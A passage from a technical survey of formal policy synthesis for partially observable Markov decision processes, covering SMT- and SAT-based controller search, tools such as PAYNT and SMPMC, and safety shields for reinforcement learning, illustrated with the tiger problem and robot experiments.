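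The first option for the goal fails because $w_0$ is 0. The second fails because $w_1$ is 0 if the agent listens and 0.5 if it opens a door. That leaves the third, which requires the agent to listen first and then open a door. If it hears the tiger on the left, then $l_1 = 0.85$, and opening the right door gives $w_2 = 0.85$ and $f_2 = 0.15$. This satisfies every constraint, and so does the same plan with left and right exchanged. The solver returns one of the two.

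### From one plan to a policy

A policy has to work for all observations, so the algorithm of Wang and colleagues tries to extend each plan into a tree:

1. The solver looks for a plan that satisfies $\Phi_k$.
2. If it finds one, the algorithm goes through the plan from the last step to the first. For each observation that the plan does not cover, it computes the resulting belief and calls itself to find a policy from there.
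3. If every branch has a policy, the algorithm joins them and stops. If some branch has none, it adds a clause that rules out every plan with the same beginning, up to and including the action that led to the failed branch, and returns to step 1.
4. When the solver finds no more plans, the algorithm increases $k$ by one, up to the maximum horizon.

Suppose the solver has returned the plan to listen, hear the tiger on the left and open the right door. Only the first step has another possible observation, hearing the tiger on the right. That observation leads to $r_1 = 0.85$, and from there the solver finds that opening the left door works. The complete policy is therefore to listen once and then open the door opposite the sound.

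With both tolerances at 0.05, the agent must hear two more sounds from one side than from the other before it opens a door. At horizon 3, the solver finds a plan in which the agent listens twice, hears the tiger on the left both times and opens the right door, which gives $w_3 = 0.970$. But if the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5 with one step remaining, and no action reaches the goal. The algorithm therefore rules out every plan that starts with listening, hearing the tiger on the left and listening again. The mirror-image plan fails in the same way, so the algorithm increases the horizon.

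A longer horizon does not help, because the sounds may keep alternating and returning the belief to 0.5 however many steps the agent has. The probability of this falls quickly, from 0.255 after two sounds to 0.017 after six and 0.001 after ten, but the requirement covers every possible sequence of observations. A solution therefore exists at horizon 2 if $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both above 0.15, but no solution exists at any horizon if $\delta_1$ is smaller. A threshold on the overall probability of success is easier to meet. An agent that listens up to six times and opens a door only at a lead of two finds the treasure with probability 0.954, so it meets a 95% threshold at horizon 7.

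### What the restriction and the incremental solver save

With $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and horizon $h$, checking each plan separately takes on the order of $|A|^h|O|^h$ solver calls. Wang and colleagues search only the goal-constrained belief space, which contains the beliefs that lie on some plan satisfying $\Phi_k$. Each plan from the solver fixes the actions, so the algorithm branches only on observations. It needs on the order of $I|O|^h$ calls, where $I$ is the number of rounds in which the solver produces a plan and the algorithm tries to extend it. Wang and colleagues expect $I$ to be much smaller than $|A|^h$ in most problems, but they do not prove it.

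Incremental SMT solving also avoids repeated work by keeping constraints on a stack, together with what the solver has deduced from them. When the horizon grows, the initial belief and the belief updates stay at the bottom of the stack. The algorithm removes only the goal constraint and the clauses that rule out failed plans, then adds one more update and a new goal constraint. It removes those clauses because the beginning of a plan that fails with a horizon of three steps may succeed with a horizon of five. In the experiments below, synthesis was faster with incremental solving than with restarting the solver at each call.

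Because the factor $|O|^h$ remains, better sensors can make this search harder, even though they make the robot's task easier. Wang compares the two extremes in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives*. If the robot perceives nothing, the policy has no observations to branch on and is a single plan, so the method needs only $I$ calls. If the robot sees the whole state, there are as many observations as states, and the number of calls can become very large. For a fully observable model, one would use methods for MDPs instead.

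### The choice between two hands

In the example of the robot that can pick up a cup with either hand, Wang and colleagues require a belief above 0.8 in having the cup and below 0.2 in a collision. Both hands collide with probability 0.1, and the left gets the cup with probability 0.9, the right with 0.85. The robot's sight is unreliable, so its belief after each observation is as follows:

| Hand | Observation | Probability of observation | Belief in collision | Belief in cup in hand |
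|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Cup | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Left | No cup | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Right | Cup | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Right | No cup | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A planner that maximises reward chooses the left hand, even with a cap of 0.2 on the expected number of collisions. Bounded policy synthesis chooses the right hand because the left one breaks both limits when the robot sees no cup.

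Wang and colleagues conclude that their formulation can give a better guarantee of both safety and success. However, the left hand collides no more often than the right and gets the cup more often. The right hand passes only because the robot sees a cup with probability 0.8 whatever has happened, so the observation carries no information. If the robot ignored what it saw after using its left hand, its beliefs would be 0.1 and 0.9 and the left hand would pass too, even though the cup and the shelf would be in the same condition. The stricter requirement is useful when the robot's next step depends on its belief. For example, if the robot carries on after seeing no cup, there is a 28% probability that it has already hit something.

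### Experiments in a kitchen

Wang and colleagues mainly test their method in a kitchen divided into 24 cells, where a PR2 robot has to pass through a region with up to four obstacles and pick up a cup. The robot knows where it starts but not where the obstacles are. Its ten actions are moving in four directions, looking in four directions and picking up with either hand. A move can fail and leave the robot where it was, and a look can miss an obstacle or detect one that is not there. With four obstacles, the model has about 255,000 states. They use the Z3 solver and a maximum horizon of 20 steps.

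In the largest test, the algorithm checked about 120 plans. Wang and colleagues estimate at least $12^{20}$ possible plans of 20 steps, or more than $10^{21}$, since each move has one outcome to consider and each look has two. The difference shows how much the goal constraint saves compared with listing every plan, though no practical planner does that. Running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, because more obstacles mean more states and longer plans.

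Proving that no policy exists can take longer than finding one. With two obstacles, the task needs at least nine steps. Wang found that computation time rose rapidly with the maximum horizon when it was below nine, because the algorithm had to rule out every plan. For horizons of nine or more, the time hardly changed, because the algorithm stops as soon as it finds a policy.

Wang, Newaz and colleagues (2021), in *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, point out that the safety requirement in these experiments limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the probability of entering one at any time during the run. The kitchen's states record only the current positions of the robot and the obstacles, not past collisions. Suppose the robot passes through ten cells, each of which independently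 contains an obstacle with probability 2%, and does not notice collisions. The probability it assigns to being in a collision never exceeds 2% at any step, but it has about an 18% chance of hitting at least one obstacle.

They suggest using chance constraints to limit the risk of the whole run. Another remedy is to add to the state a marker that stays on after a collision, like the "violated" state of the automaton in the previous section. The belief then includes past collisions. Since every branch of the policy ends in a safe belief, the overall probability of a collision stays below $\delta_2$. The marker at most doubles the number of states.

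Wang also ran a synthesised policy on a real Fetch robot, which picked up a can in an office with movable obstacles. The model's probabilities came from counting errors in 100 detections and 100 moves. Such counts are too rough for tight tolerances, because an error with a true probability of 3% has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 trials.

### Adding a reward

Bounded policy synthesis returns the first policy that meets the requirement, regardless of its reward. *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs With Boolean and Quantitative Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2019) starts from such a policy and searches for one that also maximises reward. The algorithm looks for better actions at the beliefs that the policy visits, and accepts a change only if the requirement still holds. When a new action leads to a belief for which the algorithm has no valid plan, it runs bounded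 policy synthesis again.

They compared the result with that of SARSOP, an offline planner that maximises reward, on the Tag problem. In this problem, a robot on a grid of 29 cells chases an agent that moves away from it and is visible only when they share a cell. Under SARSOP's policy, the robot's belief that it could tag the agent never exceeded 0.539, whereas the new algorithm guaranteed a belief of at least 0.6. SARSOP was not required to reach that threshold, so the comparison shows only that a policy can earn a good reward without reaching it.

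In the office, the Fetch robot was supposed to avoid two marked areas of floor if possible. The policy from bounded policy synthesis crossed both areas, but the improved policy avoided them. In one of ten runs on the robot, the sensors missed a wet-floor sign and the robot entered an unsafe state. A guarantee with a tolerance above zero allows for such a run, and ten runs are too few to check whether the tolerance holds.

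### Planning for some observations and replanning for the rest

A full policy contains branches that the robot will almost never need. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018) therefore developed an online version, in an earlier conference paper with the same title as the 2021 article. This version computes a partial conditional plan, a tree with one action at each node and branches for only some of the observations. If the robot makes an observation that the tree does not cover, it computes a new plan from its current belief.

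The user sets a limit on the replanning probability, which is the probability of leaving the tree before reaching the goal. For a tree $\gamma$ that starts at belief $b$ with action $a$ and covers the observations $O^p$, it is

$$p_{replan}(\gamma) = \sum_{o \in O^p} \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,p_{replan}(\gamma_o) + \sum_{o \notin O^p} \Pr(o \mid b,a),$$

where $\gamma_o$ is the subtree for observation $o$. The algorithm starts from a single plan and adds branches, sampling observations according to their probability, until the tree meets the limit. If a branch uses less than its share of the limit, the remaining ones may use more.

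The replanning probability is also an upper bound on the probability that the robot fails to reach a goal belief. The robot reaches a goal belief if it stays in the tree, so it can fail only if it leaves the tree and replanning does not work.

This makes the tiger problem with a tolerance of 0.05 solvable in practice. If the limit on the replanning probability is 0.3, a three-step tree is enough. It covers the cases where both sounds come from the left or both come from the right, and the sounds disagree with probability 0.255, within the limit. If they disagree, the belief returns to 0.5 and the agent computes the same tree again. With a maximum horizon of 7, it can do this twice, and it fails only if three pairs of sounds in a row disagree, which has a probability of 0.017. If the limit is 0.1, the tree must also cover one round of disagreement, so it takes five steps and has a replanning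 probability of 0.065.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a kitchen of 36 cells, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds and 50 runs per setting. The offline algorithm handled at most four obstacles. With a limit of 0.1 on the replanning probability, the online version was about five times as fast as the offline algorithm with four obstacles and solved the problem with five in around nine minutes. With a limit of 0.9, it solved the problem with seven, which has about 300 million states. In Tag, where the offline algorithm ran out of time, the online version with a limit of 0.1 took around 40 seconds in total and less than a second per step.

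The 2021 article also adds a cache that lets the algorithm reuse a plan when it reaches the same belief again. With seven obstacles and a limit of 0.7, the cache reduced the average time from 2,542 to 1,090 seconds.

The robot reached the goal in every kitchen performance test because it could always step back and try another route. To make replanning harder, Wang and colleagues removed its ability to move north, so it could get stuck between obstacles. The success rate still stayed above the guaranteed minimum at every limit. Even with a limit of 0.9, which guarantees only a 10% success rate, the robot succeeded at least 70% of the time.

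The Fetch robot showed the same trade-off under this restriction. With a limit of 0.9, it moved south after seeing no obstacle there and became trapped. With a limit of 0.1, it first moved west to gather more information and eventually picked up the can.

This kind of failure does not necessarily cause a collision. Before accepting a tree, the algorithm checks that every uncovered observation leads to a safe belief, so a robot without a new plan is still within the safety limit at that moment. The check does not cover later steps, so it is enough for a robot that can stand still among cabinets, but a car left without a plan on a motorway may not be able to stop safely.

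The online version calls the SMT solver Z3 during execution, because each observation that the policy does not cover triggers a new synthesis. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli wrote in 2023 that SMT-based synthesis "has never been applied to online and approximate solvers such as POMCP", where "solvers" means planners. If this is a claim about online use in general, the 2018 conference paper is a counterexample, since it computes approximate policies with an SMT solver while the robot is acting. However, the paper uses synthesis as the planner, without maximising a reward, rather than adding it to POMCP or another existing online planner.

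## Searching for a controller with limited memory

A finite-state controller can run forever with a fixed amount of memory, whereas the policy trees of bounded synthesis branch on every observation and end at the horizon. The controller consists of a finite set $N$ of memory states, an initial memory state $n_0$, an action function $\alpha$ and an update function $\eta$. In memory state $n$, the agent takes the action $\alpha(n)$. After observing $o$, it moves to memory state $\eta(n,o)$. In a randomised controller, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ give probability distributions from which the agent draws its action and next memory state.

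### A controller that counts

In the tiger problem, five memory states are enough to wait for a lead of two sounds. Each memory state is the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right:

| Memory state | Action | Next, after a sound from the left | Next, after a sound from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | open the left door | – | – |
| −1 | listen | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (initial) | listen | 1 | −1 |
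| 1 | listen | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | open the right door | – | – |

To find out how well a controller does, one pairs each state of the POMDP with each memory state. Since the controller fixes every choice, the pairs form a Markov chain, a model with transition probabilities but no actions to choose. Let $x_i$ be the probability of finding the treasure when the tiger's true side leads by $i$ sounds. Then $x_2 = 1$, $x_{-2} = 0$, and

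$$x_1 = 0.85\,x_2 + 0.15\,x_0, \qquad x_0 = 0.85\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_{-1}, \qquad x_{-1} = 0.85\,x_0 + 0.15\,x_{-2}.$$

The solution is $x_0 \approx 0.970$. These equations cover runs of every length, including the long alternations of sounds that no finite horizon covers.

### What a limit on memory gains and loses

Without a limit on memory there are infinitely many policies, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one of them meets a probability threshold. With five memory states, the tiger problem has $3^5$ action functions and $5^{10}$ update functions, which makes about 2.4 billion deterministic controllers. That is a lot, but a search through them ends. (The general problem for a fixed memory size is NP-complete.)

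A failed search does not rule out a larger controller that works. None of the 2.4 billion controllers reaches the treasure with probability at least 0.99, so a solver would correctly report "unsatisfiable" at that threshold. But a controller with seven memory states can wait for a lead of three, which succeeds with probability 0.995.

The failed search does not cover randomised controllers of the same size either. Suppose the agent uses the five-state controller above, but when it is one sound ahead and hears another from the same side, it opens the door only with probability 0.15 and otherwise stays in the same memory state. It then succeeds with probability 0.990. Randomising compensates for having fewer memory states, but the agent listens about 10.7 times on average, compared with 4.2 for the seven-state controller.

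Memory sizes are also hard to compare between papers because some definitions let the action depend on the latest observation as well as the memory state. Under such a definition, three memory states are enough for a lead of two, since the agent needs to remember only the lead before the last sound.

### Certain success as a SAT problem

If the agent has to reach its goal with probability one, the exact probabilities in the controller do not matter, only which actions and updates have a probability above zero. Those are yes-or-no questions, so a SAT solver can answer them. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, use four groups of Boolean variables:

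- $A_{n,a}$: the agent may take action $a$ in memory state $n$.
- $M_{n,o,a,n'}$: after action $a$ and observation $o$, the memory may change from $n$ to $n'$.
- $C_{s,n}$: the agent can get into state $s$ with memory state $n$.
- $P_{s,n,j}$: from there, the controller allows some path to the goal of at most $j$ steps.

Every memory state needs at least one allowed action, and every combination of memory state, action and observation needs at least one allowed update. The initial pair is reachable. Whenever action $a$ can lead from $s$ to a state $s'$ with observation $o$, the clause

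$$\lnot C_{s,n} \lor \lnot A_{n,a} \lor \lnot M_{n,o,a,n'} \lor C_{s',n'}$$

passes reachability on to the next pair. The variables $P$ are true at the goal, and elsewhere they follow from shorter paths:

$$P_{s,n,j} \leftrightarrow \bigvee_{a}\Big(A_{n,a} \land \bigvee_{s',o,n'} \big(M_{n,o,a,n'} \land P_{s',n',j-1}\big)\Big)$$

where $s'$ and $o$ range over the possible results of action $a$ in $s$. Finally, $\lnot C_{s,n} \lor P_{s,n,k}$ requires that every reachable pair has a path to the goal of at most $k$ steps.

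If every reachable pair has a possible path to the goal, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. Since there are finitely many pairs, the agent has at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ of reaching the goal within any $k$ steps, wherever it is. The probability that it has not arrived after $i$ such periods is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^i$, which tends to zero. The encoding also handles reach-avoid requirements. If no path leads out of a trap, a controller that can enter one has a reachable pair without a path to the goal, so the formula excludes that controller.

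In the original tiger problem, the formula is unsatisfiable for every memory size, because listening never rules out either door. In the version where rare sounds reveal the tiger's position, three memory states suffice: one for listening, one for "certainly left" and one for "certainly right". From either tiger position, the shortest path to the treasure has two steps, hearing a revealing sound and opening a door, so a small $k$ is enough even if the agent has to listen thousands of times. In bounded policy synthesis, by contrast, the horizon limits the whole run.

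An unsatisfiable formula may only mean that $k$ is too small. Once $k$ is at least $\mu$ times the number of states, unsatisfiability rules out all controllers with $\mu$ memory states. A much smaller $k$ is often enough, because the longest of the shortest paths in the model is usually far below that bound.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared the solver Minisat with an explicit algorithm that first builds a model of all belief supports. Each had a 30-minute limit, not counting the time a script took to write the formula.

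| Problem | States | Memory states | Explicit algorithm | Minisat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, smallest | 3,573 | 2 | 129 s | 0.6 s |
| Hallway, second largest | 39,273 | 2 | timeout | 1,157 s |
| Hallway, largest | 47,581 | 2 | timeout | timeout |
| Escape, 9×9 grid | 6,564 | 5 | 689 s | 60 s |
| Escape, 12×12 grid | 20,739 | 5 | timeout | 505 s |
| Rock Sample, nine rocks | 25,173 | 2 | 197 s | 79 s |

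In Escape, where a robot has to stay clear of a randomly moving pursuer, Minisat also proved that four memory states are too few. For Hallway, it proved that one is too few. This does not rule out a policy that reacts only to the current observation, because the action in the encoding depends on the memory state alone, so an agent with one memory state draws from the same set of actions whatever it sees. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that no memoryless policy exists, which does not follow if "memoryless" means a policy that reacts only to the current observation. Such a policy can need a memory state for each observation in this encoding, and the two-state controllers that Minisat found may be of this type.

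Sensors and memory can replace each other. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) adds variables that encode which observation each state produces, so that the solver designs the sensor along with the controller. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the leftmost of three cells and must grab a treasure in the rightmost. It loses if it hits a wall or grabs too early. The agent needs three memory states to count its moves if all the cells look the same, but only two if it can recognise the last cell.

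### Thresholds and products of unknowns

With a threshold such as 0.99, the numbers matter again. Let $\alpha_{n,a}$ be the unknown probability of action $a$ in memory state $n$, and $\eta_{n,o,n'}$ the unknown probability of moving to $n'$ after observing $o$. The probability $x_{s,n}$ of reaching the goal from state $s$ and memory state $n$ is 1 at the goal, 0 in a trap, and otherwise

$$x_{s,n} = \sum_{a,s',o,n'} \alpha_{n,a}\;T(s,a,s')\;O(s',a,o)\;\eta_{n,o,n'}\;x_{s',n'}.$$

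The requirement is $x \geq 0.99$ for the initial pair. The model supplies $T$ and $O$, but the other three factors are unknown, so the equation contains products of up to three unknowns. An SMT solver then has to work in nonlinear real arithmetic, which is far harder than linear arithmetic. For the randomised tiger controller above, let $p$ be the unknown probability of opening a door after another sound from the leading side. The first equation becomes

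$$x_1 = 0.85\,\big(p + (1-p)\,x_1\big) + 0.15\,x_0,$$

which contains the product $p\,x_1$. By hand one can eliminate the $x_i$ and find that the agent reaches 0.99 for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.157, excluding 0. With thousands of states and many parameters, elimination is no longer practical.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that finding a randomised controller is equivalent to finding parameter values for a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities contain unknowns such as $p$. Tools for such chains can therefore also find controllers. Some of these tools avoid nonlinear constraints. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) gives each state its own copy of every parameter, which reduces the problem to verifying an ordinary MDP. The copies may take different values, so the result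 is only a bound, but the method handled models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, which SMT-based parameter synthesis could not handle.

The equations also have false solutions. For an agent that only listens, they reduce to $x = x$, which $x = 1$ satisfies even though the agent never finds the treasure. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2020) excludes such solutions by giving states a rank. A state can have a positive probability of success only if the chosen action can lead to a state of higher rank, so the chain of ranks must end at the goal.

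Their encoding avoids the products too, by restricting the search to deterministic policies. A variable $\sigma_{o,a}$ is 1 if the agent takes action $a$ after observation $o$ and 0 otherwise, and every state $s$ with that observation has the constraint

$$x_s \leq (1-\sigma_{o,a}) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}.$$

For an action that the agent does not take, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the constraint has no effect. For the chosen action, the first term is zero and the usual linear equation remains as an upper bound. Together, the constraints form a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Winterer and colleagues recover some of the lost power by splitting states according to what the agent observed before, which amounts to adding memory. They also add actions that each stand for a fixed random mixture, such as choosing uniformly among all actions. The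 probabilities in each mixture are known, so the constraints stay linear.

### Guess and check

Once a controller is fixed, all the choices are known and only the linear equations are left to solve. Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm do this with dedicated numerical methods, which are usually much faster than a general-purpose solver. A SAT or SMT solver can therefore generate a controller and a model checker can evaluate it. If the controller fails, the solver receives a new constraint and generates another controller. Candidates can also come from elsewhere, such as the sampled runs of an online planner, and the model checker evaluates them in the same way.

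A constraint that excludes only the failed controller would barely narrow the search, since the tiger problem alone has 2.4 billion candidates with five memory states. The method depends on finding which of the controller's choices caused the failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the proposed controller includes three choices: the agent listens first, a sound from the left takes it to memory state 1, and there it opens the right door. Even if all the other choices are left open and the agent can see the tiger when it makes them, it still fails whenever the tiger is on the right and the first sound comes from the left, which has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. No controller with these three choices can therefore succeed with a probability above 0.925, so a single constraint excludes all 53 million of them.

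The bound comes from an MDP in which the agent may make the open choices differently in each state. A real controller has less freedom, so its value cannot exceed the bound. If the bound is below the threshold, no controller in the set meets the threshold. If the bound is above it, the set may contain a suitable controller, and the search has to fix more choices to find out.

### PAYNT and its combination with belief exploration

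*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) introduced this kind of search for POMDPs, and the tool PAYNT implements it. PAYNT starts with little memory and adds more step by step. Its most successful strategy for POMDPs, abstraction refinement, computes the MDP bound for a whole set of controllers instead of using a solver to propose them one at a time. It discards the set if the bound is too low and otherwise splits it.

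This works badly when a good policy needs a lot of memory. Belief exploration needs no limit on memory, but it unfolds the beliefs that can arise from the initial one, and there may be infinitely many. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) presents SAYNT, a tool that alternates between the two methods. Where the exploration stops, the agent switches to a controller that PAYNT has found, and SAYNT uses that controller's value to complete the calculation. PAYNT, in turn, first searches among controllers that use only the actions that the policy from belief exploration takes after each observation. In a small example, this reduced the number of model-checking queries PAYNT needed to find the best three-state controller from 105 to 23.

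All the benchmarks were POMDPs, and the time limit was 15 minutes. The last three columns give the best value each method found, and higher is better in all three problems.

| Problem | States | Value | PAYNT | Belief exploration | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel-20 | 6,834 | probability of reaching the goal | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Drone-8-2 | about 13,000 | probability of reaching the goal | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
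| Tiger-95 | 14 | expected reward | 7.93 | 50.38 | 50.38 |

The tiger problem has only 14 states, yet PAYNT reached less than a sixth of the best value, probably because a controller needs memory to count sounds. Belief exploration took less than a second on this problem. But PAYNT's controllers are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than those from belief exploration, which makes them easier to inspect.

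Each controller is guaranteed to achieve its reported value, but the best possible value is unknown for most of the benchmarks. In a preliminary comparison on discounted rewards, the offline planner SARSOP beat SAYNT on most benchmarks at common discount factors. SAYNT did better only on models with many reachable beliefs and a discount factor very close to one.

### Putting the model checker inside the solver

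PAYNT's other strategies check complete controllers and then work out which part of a failed one to exclude, a step that is itself NP-hard. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) checks partial controllers instead. In its method, SMPMC, an SMT solver fixes variables one after another and calls Storm as a theory solver along the way, just as an ordinary SMT solver calls one for arithmetic. As soon as the MDP bound for the choices made so far falls below the threshold, the solver treats Storm's result as a conflict and backtracks.

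The conflict rules out more policies if it leaves out irrelevant choices. In an example by Heck and colleagues, a beetle crosses a grid of coloured tiles and must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. The solver has fixed the directions for yellow, red and blue, and with these directions the beetle cannot reach its target. Since the beetle never gets to a red tile, the conflict needs to mention only yellow and blue, which rules out 16 of the 256 possible policies. A conflict that also included red would rule out only 4.

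The choices are ordinary solver variables, so the user can add constraints on them, for instance that a small decision tree must be able to represent the policy. The user can also ask for one policy that works in several environments when the agent does not know which one it is in.

Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on 372 tasks, about half of them unsatisfiable, with 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory for each. They compared it with PAYNT and with the solver Z3 run on a single SMT formula in linear arithmetic.

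| Task | Number | SMPMC | Best PAYNT strategy | Single formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that works in all environments | 112 | 77 | not supported | 24 |
| Decision tree for a POMDP, or Markov chain within a cost limit | 72 | 54 | 54 | 31 |
| Policy or Markov chain that works in all environments | 82 | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| Controller for a POMDP, or Markov chain from a given set | 106 | 88 | 86 | 30 |

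SMPMC's clearest advantage is in the first row, where most of the models are MDPs in which the agent sees its state and only the environment is hidden. In one of these models, the agent has to collect four rocks from unknown cells of a 6×6 grid. An earlier algorithm had failed to find a policy that works for all positions of the rocks, although its developers knew that one exists. SMPMC found a decision tree with five nodes and proved that no smaller tree works. The agent slips to the left in 10% of its moves, and the policy uses these slips to spiral it through the whole grid.

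On POMDPs, however, PAYNT's abstraction refinement did slightly better than SMPMC. Of the 106 tasks in the last row, 72 ask for a POMDP controller with a given number of memory states. Abstraction refinement solved 59 of these, SMPMC 56 and the single formula 26. SMPMC's small lead in the whole row comes from the other 34 tasks, which ask for a suitable Markov chain from a given set. The two methods also fail on different POMDPs. SMPMC found a memoryless policy for Refuel-20 in 15 seconds, while abstraction refinement ran out of time. But SMPMC found no such policy for any of the three drone problems, each of which abstraction refinement solved in under 13 seconds.

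Memory is the main obstacle for both. A navigation problem on a 4×3 grid has only 22 states, and Heck and colleagues set one threshold that some controller can meet and one that none can:

| Memory states | Possible controllers | SMPMC: find one | SMPMC: prove there is none | PAYNT: find one | PAYNT: prove there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.6 \times 10^{4}$ | 0.6 s | 1.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
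| 2 | $2.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 11 s | 16 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 238 s | 709 s | 1.7 s | 19 s |
| 4 | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | timeout | timeout | 149 s | 623 s |

By contrast, SMPMC took 46 seconds to find a suitable Markov chain in a set with 1.65 million states, because there were only 43 million candidates and it had to check two assignments. None of the 72 POMDP tasks allows more than four memory states. In these tasks, the action may depend on the latest observation as well as the memory state, but an agent in the tiger problem would still need five memory states to wait until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other.

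## Computing the safe actions in advance and shielding a learner

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, so it needs more freedom than a single fixed policy allows, but without restrictions it will eventually try dangerous actions. One solution is to use an algorithm to find every action that keeps a safe policy available, and let the agent choose freely among them. The designer does not need to know the rewards in advance, because the agent can learn them while taking only these actions.

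### Permissive policies

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to agents that can observe their state. In one test, a robot crosses a grid in which a janitor moves at random. The robot should use as little fuel as possible, but it learns how much fuel a surface requires only by driving over it. The probability of a collision must not exceed a limit $\lambda$. A permissive policy gives each state a set of allowed actions, and it is safe if every policy that chooses only from these sets keeps the collision probability within $\lambda$.

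An SMT solver finds the sets. The Boolean variable $y_{s,a}$ is true if the permissive policy allows action $a$ in state $s$, and the real variable $p_s$ is an upper bound on the risk from $s$. Every state needs at least one allowed action, $p_s$ is 1 in every bad state, $p_s \leq \lambda$ must hold in the initial state, and

$$y_{s,a} \rightarrow p_s \geq \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,p_{s'}$$

must hold for every state and action. The transition probabilities are known, so the constraints are linear. They also need no ranks to exclude false solutions, because a solution can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

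Combining safe policies can produce an unsafe one. In an example by Junges and colleagues, the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in one state and between $c$ and $d$ in another, and the limit on risk is 0.3. Only the combination of $a$ and $c$ exceeds it, with a risk of 0.36. A permissive policy must therefore exclude $a$ or $c$ to be safe, although each action belongs to some safe policy. The number of forbidden combinations can grow exponentially. If an agent faces 40 choices in a row and the limit permits at most 19 risky ones, every set of 20 risky choices is a separate forbidden combination, and there are about 138 billion such sets.

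The algorithm therefore computes one permissive policy after another. Within each, the agent uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to find the policy with the lowest cost. The solver then excludes that policy and looks for a new permissive one, until the cost is low enough or provably optimal. On a 5×5 grid with 625 states, the first permissive policy took 813 seconds to compute and already contained the best safe policy. In a harder problem with 1,495 states, the best cost after seven rounds was 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9. The solver searched for policies that allow many actions, and it can allow every action in a state that the agent never reaches, so it often chose permissive policies under which the agent reaches few states.

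A running count of risky choices would express the rule about the 40 choices in a single line. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. It tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure that it may still permit. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and action $a$ leads to the second choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise to safety. The budget at the second choice can then be 0.5, since $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the shield blocks $c$ if $c$ fails with probability 0.6. If $b$ leads to the second choice with probability 0.4, the budget there is 0.75 and the shield allows $c$. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

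### Shields that need no probabilities

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds shields for LTL safety requirements that must never be violated. The method combines the automaton for the formula with an abstraction, a coarse finite model, without probabilities, of what the environment may do next. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with all states in which the requirement has not yet been violated, then repeatedly removes those where the environment can leave the agent without an action that stays in the set, until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent inside it.

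One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow without any outflow would bring the tank to 100, so the shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres.

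A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works for an agent that is already trained, but the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents broke no safety rule and in most cases learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

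These shields require less information than permissive policies because they permit no risk. With a limit such as 0.3, whether an action is acceptable depends on how much risk the agent takes elsewhere, so the algorithm needs the transition probabilities. With a limit of zero, an action is allowed if it is certain to leave a safe policy available, and the agent's choices in other states do not affect this. The algorithm can therefore put all the allowed actions into one largest set, using only the model's graph of possible transitions.

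### Why only the belief support matters

In a POMDP, the agent has infinitely many possible beliefs, and a shield cannot store a list of actions for each. For requirements that must hold with probability one, Junges, Jansen and Seshia use the belief support instead, because all beliefs with the same support allow the same guarantees. To see why, suppose a policy satisfies a reach-avoid requirement almost surely from belief $b$, choosing its actions by the history of actions and observations. Let $f_s$ be the probability that it enters a trap if the true initial state is $s$, and $g_s$ the probability that it reaches the goal. Then

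$$\sum_s b(s)\,f_s = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s b(s)\,g_s = 1.$$

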